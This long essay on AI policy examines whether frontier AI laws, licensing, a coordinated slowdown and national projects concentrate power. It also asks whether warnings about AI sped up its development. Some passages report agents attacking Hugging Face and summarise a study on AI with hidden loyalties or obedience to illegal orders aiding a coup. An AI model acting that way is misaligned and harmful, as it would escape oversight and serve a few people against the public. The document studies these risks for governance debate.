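The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois probably do little to concentrate power. Their main duties fall on large developers, and they don't let officials decide who may build AI. Licences, limits on open models, a slowdown agreed among companies and a single national AI project would all carry a greater risk of concentrating power.

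### Why might companies want regulation?

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that this is the normal result of regulation. An industry has a lot to gain from favourable rules and organises to get them, while each member of the public loses only a little and hardly notices. Established companies especially value rules that keep out new competitors, because less competition lets them charge more.

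Companies can capture regulators without bribing them. Regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know far more than they do about a technical subject, as Ball (2025) explains in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how sincere campaigners can help companies get such rules. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also gained because their legal competitors had to close. They didn't have to argue for the bans in public because the Baptists already did. But the bootleggers only needed the legal shops to close, while the Baptists wanted people to drink less.

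Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" idea to AI in 2023. He cast people who fear extinction as the Baptists, and the heads of AI companies who would profit from licences as the bootleggers. His firm invests in startups that such licences might keep out of the market, so he had a financial interest too. A rule can serve the public even if a company profits from it, as DuPont did from rules to protect the ozone layer.

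### When do rules favour large companies?

As an invented example, suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork.

Small developer: $5 million ÷ $50 million in revenue = 10%

Large developer: $5 million ÷ $5 billion in revenue = 0.1%

Relative to revenue, the law costs the small developer a hundred times as much. The large developer could gain overall if the law drove some of its competitors out of business. Some of the money might also do very little for safety. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that under a rigid list of requirements, those of little importance can take up 95% of a company's compliance work. He bases this on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy.

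SB 53 avoids most of this problem by using two thresholds. Its main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Developers that pass only the computing threshold have lighter duties. If the invented law applied only above $500 million in revenue, the small developer would pay nothing and the large one would still pay 0.1% of its revenue. A company just above the threshold would pay the largest share, about 1%.

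Ball argues that a threshold based only on computing power will gradually cover smaller companies, because today's frontier models will soon be ordinary. Such a threshold can also miss advanced models. Many existing ones, he says, would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He would rather regulate companies than individual models. The EU presumes systemic risk from computing power alone, so a much smaller company such as Mistral can face nearly the same duties as Google.

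Exempting small companies from licensing would be harder to justify, because a licence is meant to stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model, and a small company's model could be as dangerous as a large one's. But waiting for approval would hurt a small company more. If approval took six months, a startup with enough cash for a year would use up half of it before it could sell anything, while a large company could live on income from its existing products.

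Limits on open models could help a few companies even more. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the model. Ball points out that users can then remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power, and the developer usually can't monitor what they do. A law requiring developers to prevent all serious misuse would therefore come close to banning open models. Exempting small developers would not solve this, because many startups and researchers rely on open models from large companies. Without those models, more of them would have to buy access from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In April 2025 Ball thought that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably still outweighed the added risk, but that this could change.

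### What have the companies lobbied for?

David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable rules and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting startups. Dario Amodei replied that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies.

His reply is convincing on startups, which SB 53 hardly affects. But a company can also use regulation against large competitors. Anthropic was publishing safety plans before SB 53 required them, so complying probably cost it less than it cost companies that had done less safety work. Each company's lobbying record is a better test of the accusation than its leaders' statements about their motives.

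| Company | Supported | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws; limits on chip exports; since June 2026, mandatory testing of frontier models | The 2025 moratorium on state laws; parts of SB 1047, before the amendments |
| OpenAI | A federal licensing agency (2023); federal rules in place of state ones | SB 1047; some stricter EU rules for general-purpose AI |
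| Google | Federal rules in place of state ones; the EU's code of practice | SB 1047 |
| Meta | Open models | SB 1047; the EU's code of practice |
| xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI) | SB 1047, which Musk endorsed personally | Colorado's 2024 AI law |

In 2023 some large companies asked for the kind of rule Stigler would have expected. Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Microsoft proposed licences for such models and for the data centres that run them. But the next year OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which didn't require licences. Their efforts to stop it are hard to explain if strict safety rules mainly help the largest companies. Ball is wary of a central AI regulator, but he says technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that would keep out competitors.

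The evidence that Anthropic supports regulation to keep out competitors is mixed. Anthropic helped weaken SB 1047, which a company with that aim would have had little reason to do. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, an Anthropic co-founder said the bill might be a risk to smaller companies. Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports is more consistent with the accusation, because these limits hold back Chinese developers, whose cheap open models compete with Anthropic's. But Amodei says he wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, which would also be a reason to support the limits.

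Anthropic's June 2026 proposal could affect competition much more than SB 53 does. Outside testers would have to check any model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Ball's objection to thresholds based on computing power would apply to this one. Open models would also be at a disadvantage to closed ones, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

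Overall, Anthropic's record on state laws looks more like sincere concern about safety than an attempt at regulatory capture. The company has also paid for some of the political campaigning for AI rules, and legislators should judge its newer proposals by how they would affect its competitors.

### Is a coordinated slowdown a cartel?

On 12 September 2026 the argument shifted from regulation to agreements among the companies themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and agents from OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

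- Each company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

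Competitors who agree to limit what they produce are usually breaking antitrust law. Such a group, called a cartel, can charge more for less because customers cannot buy elsewhere. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would require a waiver from antitrust law, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to a slowdown that made the consumers' subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The consumers did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their evidence came from the companies' public statements, which show that the companies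 wanted much the same thing but may not prove that they agreed to it.

The administration was also suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, didn't name Anthropic but said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Outside the government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) called the request "a ruse". The companies did have some allies in Congress, where senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

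Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought an exemption was unnecessary. The Chamber is a business lobby, but it chose experts with a wide range of political views. Many of them wanted the authorities to give companies guidance instead, such as telling them in advance whether a plan would be legal. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

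Another expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected this defence. The expert thought the ruling might also stop courts from weighing AI safety against a loss of competition. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can still do a lot together without a waiver. In March 2025, for instance, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement to share safety information.

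The cartel accusation has some merit. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Developers might also save money by training new models less often. But cartels normally hide their agreements, and Amodei published his plan and invited outsiders to check that Anthropic was keeping to it. The four companies would also risk letting Meta and the Chinese developers catch up if they slowed down on their own.

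A law that applied to every developer would prevent that and make the slowdown much more useful for safety. It would also protect the leading companies from being overtaken, as Ferguson feared. How well it protected them would depend on how legislators wrote the limit. If every company could improve its models only at a fixed rate, the leaders would stay ahead. If the law instead capped capability and raised the cap over time, slower companies could catch up while the leaders waited.

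In November, Amodei (2026) put more emphasis on legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may speed up its own development, and rules on the pace of frontier development. If Congress set the limits, the companies would not need to agree on them privately. He still opposes a pause, and believes Anthropic can influence other companies more when it is ahead of them. That belief gives him a safety reason to want Anthropic to stay ahead, which is also best for its business.

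The political communication scholar Dave Karpf thinks this conflict of interest is too large for Anthropic to manage by itself. He noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to officials who work inside banks, but Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties.

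Some people who fear extinction, the Baptists in Yandle's terms, are also wary of Amodei, the bootlegger. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Did Europe's privacy law help Google?

The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018, and economists have since measured its effect on competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 popular websites. These sites use software from outside suppliers for tasks such as showing advertisements and counting visitors, and the suppliers often handle personal data.

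A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised market concentration by 17%. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

This is good evidence that a law meant to restrain large technology companies can at first help them compete with smaller ones, but it is weak evidence about SB 53. The GDPR has no general exemption for small companies, whereas SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers. The GDPR also affected a market with many small suppliers, while only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, with or without regulation.

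Even if the rules exempt small AI developers, customers could still avoid them, as websites dropped small suppliers. Websites probably did so partly because they didn't want to be responsible for another company's mistakes. A hospital or bank might likewise prefer an AI developer whose safety plan has passed an official audit. Small developers might then pay for audits that the law doesn't require, or lose customers if they can't afford them.

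### Could AI rules give officials too much power?

Stronger rules would rely more on officials' judgement. A government that limits AI training has to know who owns large clusters of chips and roughly how they use them, so it would also learn a good deal about private research. Licensing officials could delay a company they disliked, or approve a model in exchange for a favour.

The Sanders-Casar bill would create a Cabinet-level department, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The president chooses and can dismiss the heads of such departments. A White House as hostile to Anthropic as Trump's was in September 2026 could use the department's power to license AI to hold back the company's models and approve a competitor's. The FRONTIER Act carries less of this risk because it allows suspensions only in emergencies.

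Officials can also pressure companies without a new law. In June 2026 the White House pushed for limits on the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which quickly drew criticism, according to Combs's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026). *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some people in the industry began to miss Biden's approach to regulation. AI executives who had backed Trump's promise of deregulation called his improvised restrictions worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026).

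The White House acted without a licensing law, so the lack of one did not protect the companies. Opponents of regulation can take this as a warning about what officials would do with more power. But a law that specified when officials may block a model, and let the developer appeal to a court, might leave officials less room for favouritism.

### Ball's alternative to a government regulator

Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, accepts that frontier AI needs some oversight but does not want one government agency to provide it. He expects doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies to see AI as a threat to their income. Each group could lobby a central regulator to make AI slower or less useful, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check its work. So a regulator could end up serving both AI companies and the industries that compete with them.

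He also doubts that a government agency would do the job well. The US agency that enforces limits on chip exports has support from both parties, but Congress has underfunded it and its computer systems are outdated.

Under his proposal, the government would authorise and oversee several competing private bodies, which would set standards and check whether developers meet them. Developers would choose whether to take part, and those who earned a certificate could not be sued for harm caused by users who misused their models.

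This would spread decisions among more people, but it has weaknesses. A reckless developer could choose not to take part. Developers might also choose the least demanding body, the problem Bullock expects with auditors in Illinois. The government would have to stop this by withdrawing a body's authorisation, and officials could abuse that power too. People harmed by a misused model would lose the right to sue its developer, and might be unable to find the user responsible or get any money from them.

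Amodei's June proposal would keep the private testers as one option but make testing compulsory. Reckless developers could no longer opt out, but the government would again decide whether a company may release its model.

### Could AI help a small group seize power?

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, published a study of how AI could help a few people carry out a coup. People who want to seize power have always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, and coups have failed when those people refused. If AI systems could do their jobs, this protection would disappear. The study describes three ways that AI could help:

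- The military and government could use AI systems that obey one leader even when the orders are illegal.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people trust.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is much better at planning, persuasion or hacking than anything its opponents have.

Heads of state, military officers, or the heads of AI companies could use any of these methods. The study recommends that AI systems follow rules against helping with a coup, that independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most powerful capabilities. The argument is about AI that does not exist yet, so there is little direct evidence for or against it.

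A single national AI project would make sole access more likely, because the government and its contractors would have no domestic competitors. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher rated as high the risk that such a project would lock in a bad future, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. This is one of their reasons for opposing it. They rated the risk as medium for both the international halt they prefer and light regulation like today's. These ratings are their own judgements, but they imply that MIRI does not consider its preferred policy safe from abuse.

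Whether a halt would concentrate power in governments depends largely on whether it also applies to them. A country could stop companies from building more powerful AI but let its army or intelligence agencies carry on in secret. Officials would then have the sole access that the Forethought study warns about. Campaigners who want a ban therefore have a strong reason to insist that it cover military projects, even though these would be the hardest to inspect.

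### Does leaving AI alone spread power?

Light regulation leaves important decisions to whoever owns the most powerful systems. Training a frontier model is expensive, so only a few companies can do it. Their leaders can use a new model internally before anyone else knows what it can do. Amodei compares this danger to the one posed by the British East India Company, a private company that came to act like a government. He concludes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI.

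Some rules would reduce the power of both companies and governments. If companies have to report what their models can do, legislators and journalists don't need to take the companies' word for it. Protecting whistleblowers makes it harder for a chief executive or a minister to keep a dangerous project secret. Much of SB 53 consists of rules like these. Licensing, by contrast, shifts power from companies to officials.

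Spreading AI more widely would be another way to prevent concentration. Vitalik Buterin, the Future of Life Institute's largest donor, has proposed investing heavily in technologies that help people defend themselves, so that many people could have powerful AI without being at one another's mercy. Barnett and Scher doubt this would work because they think some weapons, especially biological ones, are much easier to use than to defend against. If they are right, open access to very capable AI could lead to mass deaths, but if they are wrong, strict limits would concentrate power for little benefit. People who share a fear of concentrated power disagree about open models in large part because they disagree about how well defence would work.

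### How could laws limit the danger?

Legislators could make abuse harder by giving officials only narrow powers. Amodei would let the government block a model only over the four dangers in his proposal, with protections against political favouritism. A stricter law could make officials publish their reasons and let a court review them quickly. Time limits on suspensions, like those in the FRONTIER Act, would also help.

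An independent board could make these decisions instead of one official. Its members would come from more than one party and serve fixed terms that end in different years, so a new president could not replace them all at once. This protection has weakened in the United States, where the Supreme Court in 2025 let President Trump remove members of several independent boards while lawsuits over their dismissals continued.

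A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This would suit AI, because rules written today may soon be out of date. But legislators often renew such laws. Congress has repeatedly extended Section 702, a temporary power to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, despite objections that it also captures Americans' messages. An expiry date can also help companies, which only have to block a renewal to end the law.

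Amodei also suggests limits on the government's own use of AI. He wants to ban fully autonomous weapons within the United States and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for AI to analyse. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. For companies, he recommends more internal checks, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. But Anthropic designed the trust itself, so outsiders have good reason to want checks designed by someone other than the company.

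Several countries could also share control of the most dangerous work. If restarting it after a halt required the consent of several governments, no leader could approve it alone. Inspectors from other countries might notice a secret military project that a country's own courts would never hear about. But each government would have to let foreigners into its most sensitive data centres, and the group could use its shared control of AI against countries outside it.

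## Have warnings about AI sped up its development?

Warnings about AI probably did speed up its development between about 2010 and 2021, mainly because people who feared it founded and funded companies that hoped to build it more safely. The warnings contributed much less to the investment boom that followed ChatGPT. They could still push governments into an AI race, though American officials have so far discussed a national AI project more than they have funded one.

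### How a warning could work as an advertisement

Warnings about AI can speed up its development even when they provoke no backlash. Anyone who says that AI could end the world is also saying that it would be immensely powerful, and some listeners will want that power. Investors and researchers may decide that the technology is worth their money or their careers. People who accept the danger may start an AI company because they trust themselves more than whoever is ahead. A defence ministry may want the technology before an enemy has it.

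The effect of a warning depends on how much of it the listeners believe. Suppose very powerful AI would cost a government 20 units to build. The government thinks the AI would be worth only 10, so it doesn't build it. Campaigners then persuade it that the AI would be worth 100 if it stayed under control and would do 1,000 units of harm if it didn't.

5% chance of losing control: (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) − 20 = 25

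10% chance of losing control: (0.90 × 100) − (0.10 × 1,000) − 20 = −30

A government now builds the AI if it puts the chance of disaster at 5%, but not at 10%. If it expects a rival to build the AI anyway, it may go ahead even at 10%, because holding back would not remove the danger.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, a conference about machines becoming smarter than people. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, ran the summit, and the investor Peter Thiel funded it. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Thiel. Business Insider reports that he used the minute to talk about chess, which he knew Thiel loved, and that Thiel agreed to meet him and his co-founders the next day. Thiel then supplied £1.4 million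 of the £2 million DeepMind raised. Google bought the company in 2014 for $600 million.

Fear does not seem to have motivated Thiel. At the 2009 summit he had said he worried less about a robot uprising than about progress being too slow. A *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind says that he liked the investment partly because it was unfashionable, and that he stopped investing by late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, now a major donor to AI-risk groups, also invested, but only in later rounds. His fund ended up with about 1% of the company, according to a correction, apparently by Tallinn himself, to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

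So MIRI's conference helped DeepMind by introducing its founder, Demis Hassabis, to a rich enthusiast, and the warnings themselves may have persuaded nobody. Hassabis had been planning to work on AI since the 1990s and would probably have found another backer eventually. But few investors took the idea seriously in 2010, and finding one who did could have taken him years.

### Why did OpenAI's founders start it?

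The evidence is much better for OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made its founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces them. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he preferred that someone other than Google build it first, and he proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and suggested waiting until the lab was running before releasing a letter about regulation.

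The founders feared both AI itself and who would control it. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and his colleagues recorded his worry that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task.

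Musk told the same story in court in April 2026. He testified that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026) and that OpenAI resulted from a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. He said Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, so he had a reason to stress how noble that mission had been. The emails are more reliable because the founders wrote them before they fell out.

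The founders got some of this fear from people who warned about extinction. Three months before his email to Musk, Altman had recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, and Musk had praised it too. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing Yudkowsky, who considers OpenAI's founding a disaster, but the tweet is still a founder's own account of where the idea came from.

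OpenAI's mission also helped it recruit researchers when other companies could pay them more. It first offered its founding team salaries of $175,000, plus shares in startups, and added $100,000 the day after the launch. One member of the team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. When DeepMind prepared counter-offers, Altman told Musk that the recruits welcomed the offers and were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

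In January 2016 someone warned Musk that giving away AI research could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed that the lab should share less as it got closer to building powerful AI. But he thought it should share everything for now "for recruitment purposes".

### Anthropic and the cost of another competitor

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that safety researchers needed to work on frontier models, so a company that cared about safety had to build some. People who feared AI led Anthropic's first two investment rounds. Tallinn led the first, which raised $124 million, as much as MIRI would spend in 17 years at its 2025 rate. Dustin Moskovitz also took part in that round. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million in 2022.

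Each new company made it harder for the others to slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says Hassabis had planned to reach AGI first and use his lead to make it safe. That plan failed when people who didn't trust him started OpenAI, and some of them later left to form Anthropic, according to Windows Central. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after its founding, so his account is second-hand, but it fits the emails.

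OpenAI probably made the public race start earlier. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and Google had a chatbot that it had not opened to the general public. Google released a competitor within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, and it released Claude only after ChatGPT came out. This suggests that a company founded out of fear of AI can also hold back.

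Without these companies, developers that cared less about safety might have led the field. Campaigners who want safer developers could therefore count the founding of Anthropic as a success even if it sped up AI. Its founding was more clearly a setback for groups that want nobody to build superintelligence.

Fear of AI also became less important to OpenAI's decisions over time. In October 2022 Altman emailed the board that he wanted to release a small open model before the startup Stability did. He wrote that this would discourage competitors and make it harder for new ones to get funding. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which is another exhibit from Musk's lawsuit.

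### Aschenbrenner and the call for a Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner brought ideas from AI safety circles to a national security audience. He had worked for Bankman-Fried's charity and then on the OpenAI team looking for ways to control superhuman AI. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking information. Two months later he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, in which he warned that nobody yet knew how to control superhuman AI and that "failure could easily be catastrophic". He also wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China could still win the race to build it. He predicted a US government project by 2027 or 2028.

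Policymakers and national security officials passed Aschenbrenner's essay around, according to Fortune (2025), and Ivanka Trump praised it. He also started an investment fund that bets on AI's growth, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Lawfare pointed out that people raising money have a reason to exaggerate what AI will do.

On 19 November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reports that this was the first of its 32 recommendations. Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, about the danger of losing control. He acknowledged "risks along the way" but said, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability." He accepted that AGI would be powerful, but did not change his plan because of the danger.

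The essay may not have caused the recommendation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the idea had circulated in Silicon Valley for years before Aschenbrenner made it mainstream, and Altman had used the same comparison in 2015. Kuiken didn't mention the essay to Axios. He argued that China might surprise the United States at any time, which a commission on China could easily have concluded without the essay. Others soon proposed projects of their own. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) preferred to model one on the Apollo space programme, which involved more of society.

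The essay has had less effect on policy than on how people talk. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that by May 2026 AI companies had not merged into a national project, Congress had not approved a vast new budget, and the government had loosened limits on chip exports. In November 2025 Trump signed an order that compared its goals to those of the Manhattan Project, but it directed government laboratories to work on using AI for science.

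Aschenbrenner did not speak for any AI-risk group, and many people who fear extinction were angry with him. Some told Fortune that he had turned their case for caution into a sales pitch, while others agreed with most of his predictions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson feared that officials who put beating China above everything else would use the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. Campaigners also can't control what others do with their warnings.

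### Do governments hear only the part about power?

Mikhail Samin expects intelligence agencies to hear claims about what AI can do "ten times louder" than claims about its dangers. He gives a realistic example in which a campaigner argues for limits on computing power so that criminals can't get an AI system that "can hack everything". An intelligence agency may mainly learn that such a system is possible, and want one. One group's web page made a similar claim about hacking. Samin thought it might encourage investment in cyberattacks, and the group made some changes after he complained.

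This is another reason Samin wants campaigners to be open about extinction. If AI is like a gun, a government will try to keep it away from criminals and hold on to its own. It has no such reason to want a gun that goes off by itself and kills everyone, but he thinks officials won't consider that possibility unless somebody explains it.

Events in 2026 support him only in part. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was mostly about a capability, yet it led Lori Trahan to work on regulation. But Luciana Berger of ControlAI, a group that explains loss of control, still wants Britain to invest heavily in its own AI. Officials can respond to one warning with both rules and investment, so campaigners who track only legislation can miss part of a warning's effect.

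### Did warnings cause the investment boom?

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that talk of AI doom encourages investment and a race between countries. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the claim about investment as part of a wider study of whether such talk distracts from present harms. They agreed that investment had risen sharply while people were discussing extinction. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that the warnings had caused this. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development then made people more worried.

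The timing supports those who doubt that warnings sped up AI development. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more in the company in January 2023. The first big open letter warning about AI came out that March. Investors could also try ChatGPT themselves, and would have learned far more about its commercial value that way than from a warning. Demonstrations had drawn attention to AI before. Hodson reports that 280 million people watched DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

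Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the study, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter and would look bad if warnings had contributed to the AI boom. The study also relies on argument and existing figures, so it can't rule out a small effect. It points out that a warning needn't present AI as all-powerful, citing research on how AI could help people make biological weapons. That answers the claim about hype, but it wouldn't reassure Samin, who fears that a government might want a weapon.

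Even if warnings about AI did little to attract investors in 2023, earlier warnings may have helped create ChatGPT, which did attract them. OpenAI built ChatGPT, and fear of AI was one of the reasons OpenAI was founded.

### Campaigning after the money has arrived

Warnings could do more to speed up AI when the field was small. Thiel's investment of about $2.25 million made up most of DeepMind's initial funding. In 2023 the same sum would have been less than 0.01% of the funding for generative AI. Investors can now judge AI by its revenue, products and past returns, so they learn nothing new when a campaigner tells them it is powerful.

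Warnings can still lead people to start companies. In June 2024 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence to build superintelligent AI that is safe. But with many developers already racing, one more company adds less competition than OpenAI did when its founders saw Google as far ahead. Researchers may also still join AI companies because they hope to make them safer. That could speed up development if their work makes models more useful, though the companies can now attract staff without appealing to safety.

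The founding of OpenAI is therefore a poor argument for staying silent today. Even if the early warnings did great harm, silence now would not undo it, and would leave the companies' own claims about AI's power unanswered. Campaigners in 2026 should consider how much the next warning would speed up AI, and its effect through private investment would probably be very small.

Governments, however, could still put far more public money and secrecy behind a race. Campaigners can reduce that risk by warning first about losing control of AI, rather than about what it could do to an enemy. They also need to offer a credible way to restrain other countries, which is one reason the current talks between the United States and China matter to them. An official who thinks rivals will build superintelligence whatever happens may well draw the same conclusion Altman did in 2015.

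## Do these campaigns unite or divide the world's AI rules?

Campaigns about extinction risk have so far done little to divide countries' AI rules, mainly because few countries have rules on that risk. The United States and the European Union argue mostly about competition, online speech, privacy and tax. Their laws on frontier models are similar enough that a company can obey all of them with much the same safety plan. If one country banned superintelligence and others did not, their rules would diverge far more.

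### How could national campaigns divide the rules?

A campaign succeeds where local politics suit it. If AI-risk groups win a strict law in the European Union but not in the United States, companies face two sets of rules, a result known as regulatory fragmentation. Companies and investors may move work to places with weaker rules, and other governments may weaken their own rules to keep them from leaving. A government may also threaten tariffs to protect its companies from another government's rules, much as the United States used trade law to fight Europe's limits on genetically modified crops.

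AI rules are already somewhat fragmented. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite collections of more than 200 US laws and regulations and more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. They found that companies are unsure which to follow. Google's charity paid for the report, and Google would benefit from simpler rules. Many of the standards are voluntary, and most of the state laws the report describes concern how public bodies use AI.

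Very few of the world's AI rules deal with extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, found that governments had mostly regulated narrower problems such as privacy and consumer safety. The paper criticizes the EU's AI Act for this too, a little too harshly now that the code of practice accompanying the Act covers loss of control. But if the paper is broadly right, AI-risk groups can't have caused most of the fragmentation in these rules.

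Rules can also differ without conflicting. California normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's code sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. A company can comply with all three by always meeting the shortest deadline, though this takes some extra paperwork. The rules would conflict if one government ordered a company to disclose something that another had classified as secret.

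Whether companies move also depends on what a law regulates. The EU's AI Act applies to any model sold in the EU, so a company that sells there can't avoid the law by moving its offices from Paris to Texas. If a single country banned the development of superintelligence, companies could avoid the ban much more easily. Google, for instance, could avoid a British ban by moving DeepMind's most advanced research to California.

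### The Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described how EU rules often become the world's rules without any treaty, which she called the Brussels effect. It requires a large market that companies can't afford to leave, and a government willing and able to enforce strict rules there. The rules must also cover something that can't easily move, such as sales to consumers, and it must be cheaper for a company to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe. A company that has met the strict rules everywhere may then lobby its own government to adopt them, so that its local competitors have to meet them too.

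AI partly meets the last condition. A frontier model is so expensive to train that no company would train a separate one for Europe, so any rule about training or testing tends to affect the model everywhere. In a 2022 study, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the EU's AI Act to spread this way, especially through large American companies.

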